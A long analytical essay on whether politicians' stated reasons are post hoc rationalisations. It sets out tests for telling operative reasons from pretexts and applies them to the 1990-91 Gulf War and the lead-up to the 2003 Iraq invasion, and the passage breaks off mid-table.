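# Politicians' stated reasons as post hoc rationalisation

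## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Post hoc rationalisation means justifying a choice afterwards with a reason that did not produce it, whether or not the speaker knows this. People often accuse politicians of first deciding on a war, a tax or a law, and only then looking for a justification that voters, legislators or allies will accept. Such accusations are harder to prove than they look, and historians, psychologists and judges have all had to deal with them.

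Take an invented minister of transport. On Monday she decides to close a branch railway line. On Wednesday an adviser hands her a report about a weak embankment, and on Thursday she tells parliament that she is closing the line because it is unsafe. A journalist who gets hold of her diary for the week will probably write that safety was an excuse. Maybe it was. But the diary alone does not prove it, because the accusation runs together three claims:

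- The minister made the decision before she had the justification.
- The reason she stated did no work in the decision.
- She is insincere.

A stated reason is the justification a politician gives to an audience, here the embankment. An operative reason is a consideration that actually influenced the decision. A pretext is a stated reason that the speaker knows is not operative. Every pretext is therefore insincere, but many stated reasons are inoperative without the speaker knowing it.

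### How the three claims come apart

Suppose an engineer telephoned on Monday morning to warn that the embankment was slipping, and the minister decided on the spot. Wednesday's report only gave her the figures, and she made the public case three days after the decision, but safety was still her reason. It can take a week to prepare a speech defending an urgent decision made in an hour. The test therefore depends on when the consideration entered her thinking, and the date of a speech is poor evidence of that.

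A stated reason can also predate a decision without having influenced it. She might have had the embankment report on her desk since the spring but made her decision because the treasury wrote to demand savings. The journalist with the diary would miss this case, since the report is older than the decision.

A minister can give a reason that didn't affect her decision without lying. She may have read both the report and the letter, and now honestly remember the danger but not the money. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving a false account of why one chose or acted, and they have produced it in experiments. It differs from motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one already wants. A minister who wants the line closed may read an engineer's cautious paragraph as an alarm, either before or after she decides.

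The minister may instead have several real reasons. Suppose the danger, the savings and a long quarrel with the rail company all influenced her decision, and she talks about safety because her press office tells her it persuades best. She chose that reason for its persuasiveness, but it is true. If she goes on to call it her only reason, she is misleading people, though safety still influenced her decision. Much of the evidence offered as proof of rationalisation, such as memos about messaging or drafts that advisers tested on voters, shows only this kind of selection.

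A justification can also be insincere when it comes before the decision. Suppose the minister wants to punish a town that voted against her, but waits to commit herself until an engineer finds a crack in the embankment. The crack is a pretext even though she knew about it before she decided.

### Where the idea comes from

The suspicion that politicians find their reasons after they have decided is much older than the word for it, "rationalisation". Ernest Jones, a British doctor and follower of Sigmund Freud, read a short paper called "Rationalisation in Everyday Life" at the first psychoanalytic congress, in Salzburg in 1908. Freud, in *To Ernest Jones on the occasion of his fiftieth birthday* (1929), credited the paper with "a valuable concept and an indispensable term".

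In the version reprinted in *Papers on Psycho-Analysis*, Jones (1913) started from the idea that everyone feels a need to give a connected and logical account of themselves. He thought that nobody likes to admit to an irrational act, so people supply a false explanation with "a plausible ring of rationality". One of his examples is a man who grows up among Baptists. The man dislikes holding a belief merely because his friends hold it, so he makes what he believes is a dispassionate study of the evidence and ends up a Baptist. He passionately denies that he believes because his father did. His upbringing influences his belief by making the arguments seem sensible to him, while a man from a Catholic family finds the same arguments obviously fallacious.

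Jones called false explanations "evasions" when people form them mainly for themselves and "rationalisations" when they form them mainly for public consumption. He then admitted that no sharp line divides the two and that one word might do for both. Evasions are the more awkward kind for anyone studying politicians, because they mean that a false reason can appear in a diary as easily as in a speech.

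Jones's method has a serious weakness, though. He held that when a person treats a belief as too obvious to investigate, and resists investigation, an observer may rightly suspect that the belief has a hidden and unacceptable origin. By that rule, a politician's denial counts as evidence for the charge, and it is hard to see how an innocent politician could rebut it.

Harold Lasswell, an American political scientist with psychoanalytic training, carried the idea into politics in 1930 with a formula for the making of a "political man":

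p → d → r = P

Here p stands for the private motives a person forms in the family and in early life, d for their displacement onto public objects, r for the rationalisation of that displacement in terms of the public interest, and P for the resulting political man. The arrow means "transformed into". For example, a son represses his hatred of his father, turns it on kings or capitalists, and explains it to himself and others as anger at the exploitation of workers. Lasswell thought that the last step made the conduct political. In his view, a man who kills a king on impulse because the king insulted his sister is not a political man, since he has not recast his grievance as a matter of public interest.

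Michael Parenti reasonably objected that political psychology of this sort reduces the significance of political life. Whether a socialist hated his father has no bearing on whether the factory underpaid its workers, and a reader who concentrates on the father may never consider the wages. Lasswell himself allowed that a political man may find strong objective support for his views, and that the private motives behind his first commitment may by then have little force. If so, a reason that began as a rationalisation can become his actual reason, and the origin of a belief does not settle why he holds it now.

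In 1940 the sociologist C. Wright Mills proposed that scholars study motives as vocabulary instead of looking for hidden springs of action. By vocabulary he meant the terms in which people explain their own conduct and account for other people's, with different terms acceptable in different social situations. A researcher following Mills would ask why the minister, before this parliament, spoke of safety and kept quiet about savings. That is a good question, and public speeches alone can go a long way towards answering it, but the answer would leave open whether safety moved her. *Reexamining Mills on Motive* (1991) traces sociology's neglect of motive to a similar substitution, in which scholars took up talk about motives and dropped the older interest in what people's actions mean to them. It assigns Mills only part of the blame, because his main concern was with vocabularies and his programme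 for studying them had never been carried out.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied perception in foreign policy, argued in *Understanding Beliefs* (2006) that a policy can produce the beliefs that support it. Leaders commit to a policy and then come to believe whatever would make the commitment reasonable. This claim is about what leaders think, so it goes further than one about what they tell the public.

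In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis used the American officials who planned the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example. He believed that they felt a high sense of threat. Accepting that the occupation would probably be long and costly would have forced them to face the obstacles in their way, so they adjusted their estimates of the occupation to fit the policy, which gave them psychological comfort and political support. In his account, the sense of threat was an operative reason that drove the decision, and the optimistic forecast was a rationalisation that followed it. A single case for war can contain both, which is an argument for testing each reason separately instead of passing a verdict on the leader.

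Jervis saw something similar in arms races. Leaders who feel compelled to build up their forces often believe that other countries will not feel threatened, because they think their own good intentions are obvious. This belief lets them blame the other side for any arms race that follows.

### Three tests and how they mislead

Jervis thought that leaders' professed beliefs "often are rationalizations to serve political and psychological ends", but he also thought it too easy, and condescending, for scholars with hindsight to claim that they can see the true motive behind what a leader said. A careful observer therefore needs evidence that could count for or against rationalisation, and there are three places to look for it.

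One test is whether the leader made the decision before adopting the stated reason. An order, a budget authorisation or the minutes of a meeting may be enough to date the decision. The date for the reason should be the earliest sign that the leader had it in mind, which may be months before the first speech that mentions it. If the decision clearly came first, the reason cannot have produced it.

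Both dates are hard to establish. Leaders lean towards a course, order preparations, hesitate and sometimes turn back, so a historian who treats the first preparations as the decision will find that almost every justification came late. People also hold reasons without writing them down, and the minister's telephone call with the engineer may have left no trace. A policy that runs for months also involves many decisions. A reason the minister first thinks of on Wednesday cannot explain Monday's choice, but it may be what stops the minister from reversing that choice on Friday. Anyone applying the test therefore has to specify which decision the reason is meant to explain.

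The test of the private record compares the reasons a leader gave in private with those given in public. It uses cabinet minutes, memoranda, letters, diaries and recordings, preferably material that dates from before the outcome was known and comes from people who did not expect it to become public. Of the three tests, this one bears most directly on sincerity. If a minister tells parliament that an embankment is unsound but writes to a colleague that it is perfectly sound, the letter shows that she did not believe what she told parliament.

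Such finds are rare, and most private papers are less reliable. Officials usually write memoranda to persuade a superior, ministers speak in cabinet to persuade colleagues, and diarists may be writing for future readers. So if a leader's private and public reasons match, the leader may have used the same arguments on both audiences, or may have believed a false account, as with the "evasions" that Jones described. A mismatch is also inconclusive by itself, because a minister with several real reasons may truthfully have talked about money to the treasury and about safety to parliament.

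A department's surviving files may also faithfully record the reasoning of people who did not make the decision. Jervis recounts that Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger wanted to run foreign policy from the White House and keep much of it secret from the rest of the government. At the Moscow summit, Kissinger accepted a change in the permitted size of Soviet missile silos without understanding what it allowed. The experts on his own arms control delegation could have told him if he had kept them informed. Even the decision-makers' own papers may reveal no clear operative reason, because, as Jervis pointed out, professed beliefs sometimes reflect a failure to think through a complicated situation.

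The most direct test of whether a stated reason influenced a decision is the test of removal, which is whether the decision would have changed if that reason had been absent or refuted. Researchers cannot rerun a cabinet meeting, so their evidence about real decisions is indirect. Sometimes the reason is later discredited, and they can see whether the policy changes. Sometimes they can find a comparable case in which the same reason was available but the leader did nothing. Experiments can provide better evidence because researchers can randomly give a reason to some people and withhold it from others.

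Jones gave an example from medicine. For centuries doctors prescribed valerian for hysteria because they thought that the womb wandered around the body and that foul smells would drive it back into place. Doctors kept using the drug after they abandoned the theory. Neurology teachers, who needed a reason to give their students, now explained that valerian was an "antispasmodic". Some authorities marvelled that the ancients had found a useful treatment for such an absurd reason. When a practice stays the same while its justification changes, habit is more likely to explain it than either justification.

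The inference is less safe with political decisions. If the danger and the savings would each have been enough to close the railway line, it would still have closed without either one. Applied mechanically, the test would wrongly imply that neither consideration mattered. Decisions can also be hard to reverse. Once workmen have torn up the track, the minister may refuse to reopen the line even if she learns that the embankment was sound, so her refusal is weak evidence about why she closed it. Keeping troops in a country after the original reason for sending them has collapsed is similarly weak evidence about why a government sent them, because withdrawal has drawbacks that nobody faced at the start.

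The test can also err in the other direction and make a pretext look like an operative reason. The minister who wanted to punish the town could not close the line until an engineer found a crack. Without the crack the line would have stayed open, so safety affected the outcome even though she cares nothing about it. Safety gave her permission to act but was not her motive, which is roughly how the historian Quentin Skinner thought insincere reasons can still constrain the people who use them. One way to tell permission from motive is to offer a cheap repair. A minister who worries about the embankment will accept it and keep the trains running, while one who wants to punish the town will look for another reason to close the line.

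## The Gulf War of 1990–91: new reasons for a policy already under way

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later President George H. W. Bush ordered American troops to Saudi Arabia, and by mid-January the United States was at war. During those months, the reasons Bush gave the public changed. Some that he had hardly stressed in August became main themes in late October, shortly before he announced that he was sending about 200,000 more troops. Many writers have concluded that he was looking for whatever reasons would rally support. That claim is easier to test here than in most wars, because the US government has declassified minutes, a telephone record and secret orders from the crisis.

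The policy took shape in stages. On the morning of the invasion, Bush told reporters he was not discussing intervention, then met his advisers. The National Security Council's minutes, *Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait* (1990), record a conversation mostly about oil, pipelines, military options and how powerful Iraq would become with Kuwait's money. Richard Darman, the budget director, thought the United States could defend Saudi Arabia but doubted it could liberate Kuwait. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, said in Frontline's *Interview with National Security Advisor, Brent Scowcroft* that his colleagues' resigned tone distressed him.

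By the end of that weekend Bush had gone much further, telling the press on 5 August, "This will not stand, this aggression against Kuwait." The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *George Bush (Sr) Library*, a guide to the archive, quotes Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, calling this "a giant step". It also quotes Bush's later admission that he did not know whether he had decided by then that force would be necessary.

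Pfiffner (1993), in *Presidential Policy-Making and the Gulf War*, traces the decision through the autumn. In late September Powell put the case for letting sanctions strangle Iraq, and Bush replied, "I don't think that there's time politically for that strategy." In early October Bush asked for a briefing on an offensive. On 24 October he told Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, that he was leaning towards a build-up large enough to drive Iraq out, and he made the decision by the end of the month. Robert Gates, then Scowcroft's deputy, recalled in the Miller Center's *Interview with Robert M. Gates* (2000) that Bush stood up, told Cheney he could have the larger force and should ask if he needed more, and left.

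Bush announced the troop increase on 8 November, just after the congressional elections. Pfiffner thinks Bush had virtually decided to attack by 17 December. The bombing began on 17 January 1991.

### Counting the reasons

Steven Hurst, in *The Rhetorical Strategy of George H. W. Bush* (2004), set out to show that the change in Bush's reasons was real and deliberate. He went through the president's published statements from 2 August to 14 January and counted references to six subjects. He counted a subject once per speech or answer, however often Bush repeated it there, but counted it again if it came up in another speech or answer the same day. A second person coded the October statements and agreed with him in about 90 per cent of cases.

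| Reason | References | When Bush used it |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi aggression | 113 | Evenly throughout |
| American hostages in Iraq | 51 | Peaks in August and November |
| Human rights abuses in Kuwait | 47 | 28 of them between 18 October and 5 December |
| Oil | 42 | Throughout, with changing arguments |
| Saddam Hussein's character | 25 | 19 of them between 15 October and 30 November |
| Iraqi nuclear weapons | A handful | Hardly at all before November |

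"Aggression" here includes upholding international law and restoring Kuwait's sovereignty, because Hurst treated all three as the same argument. Verbal attacks on Saddam, Iraq's ruler, were not strictly a reason for the policy, but Hurst included them because they helped to justify it.

Hurst also looked at how Bush framed each reference and whether he had raised the subject himself, because a count alone would not distinguish a grudging answer from a prepared passage. This matters most for the hostages. Iraq had trapped thousands of foreigners in Kuwait and moved some of them to likely military targets as human shields. In August Bush spoke about the Americans among them almost only when reporters asked, and he called them "inconvenienced people who want to get out". Between 23 October and 3 November he brought them up eleven times unprompted. Hurst thinks the early reticence made sense,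 because Bush wanted Saddam to believe that hostages would not shape American policy, but that reasoning applied just as well in October.

Bush's remarks about Kuwait changed in a similar way. He made one strong statement about Iraqi brutality on 15 August and then said little until mid-October, when he began to describe torture and summary executions in detail. On 16 October he told a fundraising breakfast in Iowa that Iraqi soldiers had unplugged the oxygen to incubators holding 22 premature babies. It became a favourite story of his, and newspapers and television repeated it.

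The story was false. Six days before the Iowa breakfast, a fifteen-year-old girl had told a congressional caucus that she had seen soldiers take babies out of incubators in a Kuwaiti hospital. In 1992 the journalist John MacArthur revealed that she was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador in Washington. Hurst, citing books by MacArthur and Douglas Kellner, calls the story a fabrication by Kuwaiti officials and the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton.

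The incubator story is good evidence that somebody deceived the public, and people who think the reasons for the war were bogus often cite it first. But Bush used it as a pretext only if he knew it was false, and neither Hurst nor the declassified papers show that he did. The story also reached him two months after he had sent the first troops, so it cannot explain why he sent them.

### Three ways of talking about oil

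Of all his reasons, Bush was least honest about oil, although he was open about it at first. On the day of the invasion he told reporters that the United States depended on the Middle East for nearly half of its energy needs. The next day, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990), he attributed his strong feelings to "the energy requirements of the world, plus the direct violation of international law". The State Department listed the free flow of oil among its four policy aims that same week, according to a chronology on GulfLINK (1996), a Pentagon archive.

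Bush reversed himself as protesters shouted "no blood for oil" at him. "We are not in the Middle East to protect oil," he said at a rally in Michigan on 16 October, and by 3 November he had said six times that the fight was not about oil.

On 8 November Bush again cited oil as a reason, this time stressing the harm to other countries. He said Iraq's invasion was causing hardship in the countries least able to bear it, meaning the Third World and the new democracies of Eastern Europe. But according to Time's *America Abroad*, his secretary of state, James Baker, told Americans that same month that the crisis came down to one word, "jobs".

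In private, Bush and his advisers treated oil as a major concern throughout the crisis. In the White House's record of 3 August, *Telephone Call to President Mitterrand of France* (1990), Bush warned that Saddam now controlled enough oil and money to alter the strategic balance and affect prices. The White House's *National Security Directive 45* (1990), a secret order of 20 August, listed access to oil first among American interests in the Gulf and cited protecting those interests as a reason for sending troops. The order for war, the White House's *National Security Directive 54* (1991), also opened with oil.

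The private record shows that what Bush said in Michigan was untrue, since he had signed a document contradicting it eight weeks earlier. He denied a real reason, but he did not need to invent a replacement, because he had been talking about aggression since the first day. Scowcroft offered the best defence available when he told Frontline that aggression was at the heart of the matter and that oil gave it "enormous urgency". Bush may have meant something like that, but what he told the crowd was less careful.

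### Why the reasons changed in October

Hurst's explanation is that Bush and his staff thought they were losing public support. On 14 September Bush wrote in his diary that a new poll had 57 per cent supporting him and 23 per cent against, up from an earlier 7 per cent. He added, "I worry, worry, worry about eroded support". Baker wrote in his memoirs that for weeks he had been frustrated by the administration's failure to state "a single coherent, consistent rationale". Robert Teeter, Bush's pollster, told Bush several times in October that he was using too many reasons. Teeter recommended focusing on Iraq's aggression and the hostages, which he thought had the greatest public appeal, and Baker agreed that they should play up the hostages.

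They did so almost at once. Baker gave the hostages new prominence in a speech in Los Angeles on 29 October. Two days later Bush raised them on three occasions, and a reporter asked him whether he was using them as a pretext for confrontation. Hurst points out that Bush had insisted for months that he would give sanctions time to work, but was now about to announce a much larger force and needed to prepare the public for it.

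Officials were worrying about which reasons would persuade the public before the polls were taken. The National Security Council's *Minutes of NSC Meeting on Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait* (1990) show Scowcroft predicting on 4 August that the American people would support a military response. Cheney was less sure, saying that the oil mostly went to Japan and that "we will be seen as helping royal families".

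This is strong evidence of why Bush talked so much about hostages in late October, but weaker evidence of why he had sent an army to Saudi Arabia in August or why he doubled it. Teeter was choosing among reasons the administration already had, as pollsters later did for the Clinton health plan. His advice also does not fit what happened very well, since one of his two recommendations was the argument Bush had used most from the beginning, and Bush kept adding reasons even though Teeter's main complaint was that there were too many.

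The test of order is less damning than the dates of the speeches suggest. Hurst argues convincingly that Bush knew about the hostages and the abuses in August, so a new concern about them cannot explain why he suddenly took them up in October. But if Bush had them in mind in August, they could have influenced the decision to double the force, even though they entered his speeches late.

The papers contain several reasons that officials held early and used publicly much later. Bush told Mitterrand on 3 August that the Saudi king had compared Saddam to Hitler, and the next day he told his advisers that lots of people were making the same comparison. In October and November he made it repeatedly himself and reminded audiences about the Nuremberg trials. Scowcroft traced these remarks to Bush's reading about the Nazi invasion of Poland in a history of the Second World War. The book may account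 for the references to Poland, but Bush had already heard the Hitler comparison in August.

Some evidence also suggests that the reports from Kuwait affected Bush. On 28 September the emir of Kuwait visited the White House and told him about alleged atrocities. Scowcroft, the only other American official in their private meeting, told reporters that "what's happening inside Kuwait affects the timetable" for going beyond sanctions, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). That was more than two weeks before Bush's run of speeches about atrocities, and about a month before he settled on the larger force. If the reports influenced his decision, one would expect to see signs of it at about this time. On 31 December, in a letter later published by Forces News, Bush told his children that he saw the crisis as good versus evil and that "yes, it is that clear".

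The letter is weaker evidence than it looks, because by then Bush had been comparing Saddam to Hitler in public for more than two months, and Jervis argued that leaders can come to believe what their policy requires. Scowcroft was defending a war he had helped to plan. Even so, the most likely reading is that Bush was really moved by what he heard about Kuwait and also found it useful to talk about.

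Of the new arguments, the nuclear one most plausibly reflects new information. In autumn 1990 a special intelligence estimate concluded that Iraq could have nuclear weapons within a year, much sooner than officials had thought. Hurst accepts that this may have changed the administration's concerns, but objects that officials had known about Iraq's nuclear efforts before the crisis and had done nothing. This objection is not very strong, because a government might tolerate a slow weapons programme in a country it hopes to win over, but become afraid when the programme turns out to be faster and the country has seized its neighbour.

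### Adding reasons and replacing them

On 30 November Bush opened a news conference by giving most of his reasons together. He cited aggression, vital interests, Saddam's brutality, Iraq's weapons and the danger that Saddam would control a key resource. He then said, "Our objectives remain what they were since the outset" (Bush, 1990, *The President's News Conference*). The documents mostly support this claim.

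In his August address on the deployment, which American Rhetoric reproduces, Bush named four aims:

- Iraq's complete and unconditional withdrawal from Kuwait
- the return of Kuwait's legitimate government
- the security and stability of the Persian Gulf
- the protection of American lives abroad

The secret directive of 20 August contains the same four aims, and so does the secret order for war in January. The January order adds that military operations will end only when Bush decides that these aims have been met. It tasks the military with destroying Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological capabilities to achieve them. Removing Saddam was to become an explicit objective only if Iraq used such weapons, supported terrorism against the coalition or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields.

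When a leader adds reasons for a policy but keeps giving the first, the first may still be driving it. Replacing a reason is more suspicious, because a leader who withdraws the original justification but continues the policy probably had another reason for it. This is why the missing weapons drew so much attention after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Bush added several reasons in the autumn of 1990 and kept citing "aggression" throughout. The closest he came to replacing a reason was his denial about oil, which lasted less than three weeks.

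Events also provided some evidence for the test of removal. Before August 1990 Saddam was already brutal and already wanted nuclear weapons, yet the administration offered him what Scowcroft called "a modest carrot", hoping for normal relations and trade. Saddam's brutality and nuclear ambitions were evidently not enough by themselves to make Bush confront him. Then, in early December, Iraq released the remaining hostages. Bush mostly stopped mentioning them and preparations for war continued, so the war did not depend on the hostages either, whatever part they had played in October.

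Bush stopped the war after a hundred hours of ground fighting, with Kuwait free and Saddam still in power. He did so even though retreating Iraqi troops had set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, which met one of the conditions in his own order for making Saddam's removal an objective. This is more revealing still, because someone who had gone to war mainly to punish a new Hitler would have found it hard to stop there.

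The administration wanted Saddam gone but was not willing to march on Baghdad to remove him, so Hurst oversimplifies in saying that his removal was never among its objectives. At the meeting on 4 August, Baker described a strategy that included toppling Saddam through sanctions and covert action. Scowcroft admitted that they had expected the defeated Iraqi army to turn on him.

No event separates opposing aggression from protecting oil as motives in the same way, because the invasion raised both concerns at once. When Frontline asked Scowcroft why Kuwait mattered, he talked first about the danger that Iraq would dominate the oil producers' cartel. A sceptic may reasonably doubt that Bush would have sent half a million troops to rescue a country in a region without oil, and nothing in these papers shows whether he would have. An Iraqi withdrawal would have been a useful test, like the cheap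 repair offered to the transport minister, because it would have met the August demands while leaving Saddam and his weapons programmes in place. But Saddam never offered to withdraw on Bush's terms.

Some critics suspected that Bush went to war to rescue his presidency, a motive he never stated. His popularity was falling that October, and his remark to Powell about there not being "time politically" for sanctions seems to support the suspicion. But he may have been referring to the international coalition, which Scowcroft feared would fall apart before sanctions worked. Bush was also taking a large personal risk. According to an article on the History News Network, he alluded in five diary entries between 12 December and 13 January to the possibility of impeachment if he fought without Congress's approval and the war went badly. Baker, in Frontline's *Interview with Secretary of State James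 Baker*, thought that Bush would have gone ahead even if he had lost the vote in Congress. Domestic politics may still have been one motive among several, but it is hard to believe that Bush fought the war purely to improve his poll ratings.

Bush chose and timed his added reasons largely for their effect on the public, but there is little evidence that his original reason was false.

### What the new reasons did to public opinion

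The new reasons do not seem to have achieved what Bush wanted. Hurst relied on the political scientist John Mueller's collection of polls from the crisis, which shows approval of Bush's handling of the Gulf falling from highs of 76–83 per cent to lows of 57–68 per cent in mid-October. But on narrower questions, Americans were not significantly more likely in October than in August to think that sending troops had been a mistake, or significantly less likely to think the situation worth a war. Bush had also just broken his promise not to raise taxes, and anger about that may have lowered his ratings on the Gulf.

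People were also less confused than Baker feared, at least by one measure. In polls that asked whether they had a clear idea of why the troops were there, 70 per cent or more said yes throughout. However, a New York Times/CBS poll in the GulfLINK (1996) chronology found that the share who thought Bush had not explained the deployment clearly enough rose from 34 per cent in August to 51 per cent in November. People can believe they know why a president is acting and still think he has explained himself badly. The November figure also came after several weeks of new explanations, which counts against the idea that those explanations helped.

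Support for the policy did not rise after mid-October, and Americans remained divided between war and waiting for sanctions until the bombing started. Hurst concedes that the new reasons may have prevented a further fall, but he found them no more popular than the argument from aggression, which Bush already had. Large majorities said that oil was not worth soldiers' lives and that petrol prices were not worth a war, but when pollsters asked about oil neutrally, 70 per cent or more regularly supported protecting the West's supplies. Bush may have spent those weeks denying a reason that most voters would have accepted.

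The standard by which people judged the result may have changed. In one August poll, 67 per cent favoured removing Saddam from power, which made it the least popular of five reasons to act. By November, removing him and destroying his nuclear programme had overtaken protecting oil and liberating Kuwait by a clear margin. Hurst admits he cannot prove that Bush's speeches caused this, since large majorities had favoured both goals from the start and Saddam's treatment of the hostages gave people their own reasons to want him gone. He claims only that Bush made these goals respectable when he did not need to, and then did not achieve them.

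Within weeks of the ceasefire, only 52 per cent of Americans thought the war had been totally or largely successful, and the figure fell further by June. In another poll, 45 per cent of those who called the war only partially successful wanted to resume military action to remove Saddam, compared with 19 per cent of those who called it a total success. Bush was also dissatisfied. He wrote in his diary on 28 February that "It hasn't been a clean end", and he regretted the lack of a formal surrender like the one that had ended the Second World War (Los Angeles Times, *Bush Regrets Not Removing Hussein, He Writes*).

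## The invasion of Iraq in 2003: the public case and the private decision

In March 2003 President George W. Bush invaded Iraq with British help and overthrew Saddam Hussein. He had told the public that Saddam was hiding chemical and biological weapons, was trying to build nuclear ones and might pass them to terrorists. Nobody found the stockpiles or a revived nuclear programme. Their absence proves that Bush was wrong about the weapons, but not that they were a pretext, as many people concluded, because leaders can go to war over a danger they wrongly believe exists. It is harder to establish what Bush and his advisers believed before the war, and whether that belief led them to invade.

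### Twenty-seven reasons

The Bush administration gave many reasons for invading Iraq besides the two most people remember, Iraq's weapons and its supposed links to terrorists. Devon Largio, an undergraduate at the University of Illinois, counted 27 reasons for the war in a thesis she finished in 2004. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Bush administration has used 27 rationales for war in Iraq, study says*, she logged about 1,500 statements and news stories and traced 23 of the reasons to the administration. Her sources were Bush and six of his officials and advisers, four senators, the Congressional Record, the New York Times and the Associated Press.

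She divided the material into three periods:

- 12 September to December 2001, just after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington
- late January to April 2002, starting with the speech in which Bush put Iraq in an "axis of evil"
- 12 September to 11 October 2002, from Bush's speech to the United Nations until Congress authorised force

Largio found five reasons that were prominent in all three periods she studied, according to the thesis extracts in *Begründungen für den Irakkrieg*, from the German peace-research archive AG Friedensforschung: the war on terror, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, the lack of inspections, the removal of Saddam's regime and Saddam's evil character. A sixth, freeing the Iraqi people, appeared early and became more prominent. In early 2002 only Bush talked about Iraq's broken promises to the UN, but by the autumn every official in the study did.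 Largio also found that no administration official said "imminent threat", a phrase many people later remembered as the core of the case. She didn't think this excused them, since they had spoken of a "grave and gathering danger" and done nothing to correct the impression.

Largio's count of 27 reasons is less damning than it sounds, because it depends on how finely she divided them. A lack of inspections is hard to separate from a fear of weapons, and removing the regime is an aim that itself needs a reason. Her list also includes a remark by Senator Joe Lieberman that Saddam hated the United States, and her periods leave out the summer of 2002 and the last five months before the invasion. Her more useful finding is that the main reasons changed little. Thirteen of the sixteen reasons that appeared before the last period came up again later, so the case made in autumn 2002 was mostly an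 enlarged version of the one made in autumn 2001.

*Rhetoric and Recollection* (Bahador, Moses and Lafi Youmans, 2017) analysed the administration's official speeches and statements and found that international law, human rights and freedom were at times more common justifications than weapons or terrorism. After the invasion, when officials who couldn't produce any weapons talked about the Iraqis they had freed, critics accused them of switching to a new reason. Officials had already given that reason before the invasion, but they now needed to rely on it more.

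Democracy is a more doubtful case. Butt (2019), in *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?*, argues that the administration began to stress it only in the spring of 2003, with the war under way, and that the available pre-war documents refer more often to a "stable, law abiding Iraq". That date is slightly too late, since Bush said in a February 2003 speech, quoted in Stieb's *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), that the world had "a clear interest in the spread of democratic values". The promise to free Iraqis from a dictator, which is different from a promise to give them a democracy, had been part of the public case for much longer.

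### A war plan without a decision meeting

The concern about weapons came before the decision to invade. On 27 July 2001, more than six weeks before the 11 September attacks, Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld sent a memo about Iraq to Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser. He predicted that within a few years the United States would have to confront "a Saddam armed with nuclear weapons", according to the National Security Archive's *The Iraq War* (2010), a collection of declassified documents. He also wrote that success in Iraq would "enhance U.S. credibility and influence throughout the region". This private memo thus contained both the public reason for the war and the reason that many critics consider the real one.

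The decision is much harder to date. On the afternoon of 11 September 2001, Rumsfeld asked for information to judge whether the United States could strike Saddam as well as Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. Bush's advisers argued about Iraq at Camp David that weekend. *A strange interview last year* (Guibert, 2004) reposts a Pentagon transcript in which Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, later said that the debate had appeared to be about "not whether but when", although he thought there was a deeper disagreement over whether Iraq belonged in the strategy. Bush chose to deal with Afghanistan first.

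On 21 November Bush told Rumsfeld to update the plans for a war with Iraq and keep it secret. Six days later Rumsfeld flew to Florida to brief Tommy Franks, the general who would command the invasion. His talking points included a list of ways a war might start. Saddam might attack the Kurds in the north, the United States might discover that he was connected to the September attacks or the anthrax letters that followed, or there might be a dispute over weapons inspections. The entry on inspections had an instruction next to it: "Start now thinking about inspection demands."

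Butt takes this as a sign that the decision to invade came before the concern about weapons. It is awkward for Bush's defenders, because officials who wanted inspectors to disarm Iraq would hope for the inspections to go well, and here a dispute over them was one of the ways a war might start. But military planners have to consider how a war might begin, and an attack on the Kurds was a real possibility.

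The same notes include an instruction for Franks to "focus on WMD" (weapons of mass destruction). The National Security Archive presents this as evidence that officials were already looking for a justification. Douglas Feith, the Pentagon official who helped to draft the notes, however, wrote in a memoir quoted by 911plus that Rumsfeld thought the greatest danger was an extremist group with a biological or nuclear weapon, and wanted the campaign to stop Iraq from supplying one. Three words aren't enough to show which account is right. Feith's explains why they would appear in a military instruction, but he was defending a war he had helped to plan.

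By the spring of 2002 Bush was talking as if he had made up his mind. In March he interrupted a meeting between Rice and three senators to say of Saddam, "We're taking him out." In April he told a television interviewer that he had decided Saddam needed to go. When Richard Haass, a senior State Department official, raised doubts in July, Rice told him not to waste his breath because the decision had been made. Haass's story is the strongest evidence of the three, because Bush could want Saddam gone without having chosen an invasion. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, when Congress passed a law supporting Iraqi opposition groups.

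On 23 July 2002, Prime Minister Tony Blair met his ministers and military and intelligence chiefs to discuss Iraq. The minutes, written by his aide Matthew Rycroft, leaked in 2005 and became known as the Downing Street memo. PBS's *Text of Downing Street Memo* gives them in full. Richard Dearlove, the head of the foreign intelligence service, had just returned from talks in Washington. He reported that people there now saw military action as inevitable and that Bush wanted to justify it by the combination of terrorism and weapons. Critics of the war most often quote the next sentence: "But the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy."

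Geoff Hoon, the defence secretary, said at the same meeting that "no decisions had been taken", although he thought the Americans would most likely attack in January. Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, thought Bush had clearly decided to act but hadn't settled the timing. Straw also called the case thin, because Saddam wasn't threatening his neighbours and had less capability in weapons of mass destruction than Libya, North Korea or Iran.

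Dearlove's report is good evidence of the mood in Washington, because he was talking confidentially to people who needed an honest account. It is weaker evidence of what Bush had decided, since it is an aide's summary of what an intelligence chief had concluded from conversations with unnamed Americans. The word "fixed" is also vague. It could mean that officials were inventing evidence, which would certainly be deception, or that they were selecting the most persuasive parts of it or falling into motivated reasoning about doubtful reports, which might not be.

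The minutes also show that the people at the meeting thought Iraq had the weapons. The chief of the defence staff asked what would happen if Saddam used them on the first day of the war. Someone else said he could also use them on Kuwait, and Hoon added Israel. They could therefore fear the weapons and still doubt that they were a good enough reason for war.

Nobody has found a meeting at which Bush and his advisers weighed the arguments and decided to invade. Robert Gates remembered the elder Bush standing up in 1990 and telling Dick Cheney that he could have his larger force, but there was apparently no such moment in 2003. Butt notes that Richard Armitage, Powell's deputy at the State Department, and George Tenet, the director of the CIA, said that officials never debated whether to go to war. Scholars have proposed different dates for the decision. Stieb, who surveys twenty years of their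 work, lists the dates given by Butt and Haass alongside those given by the political scientist Michael Mazarr and the historians John Prados and Melvyn Leffler.

| Who | When Bush decided |
|---|---|
| Butt | Very soon after 11 September 2001, perhaps the same day |
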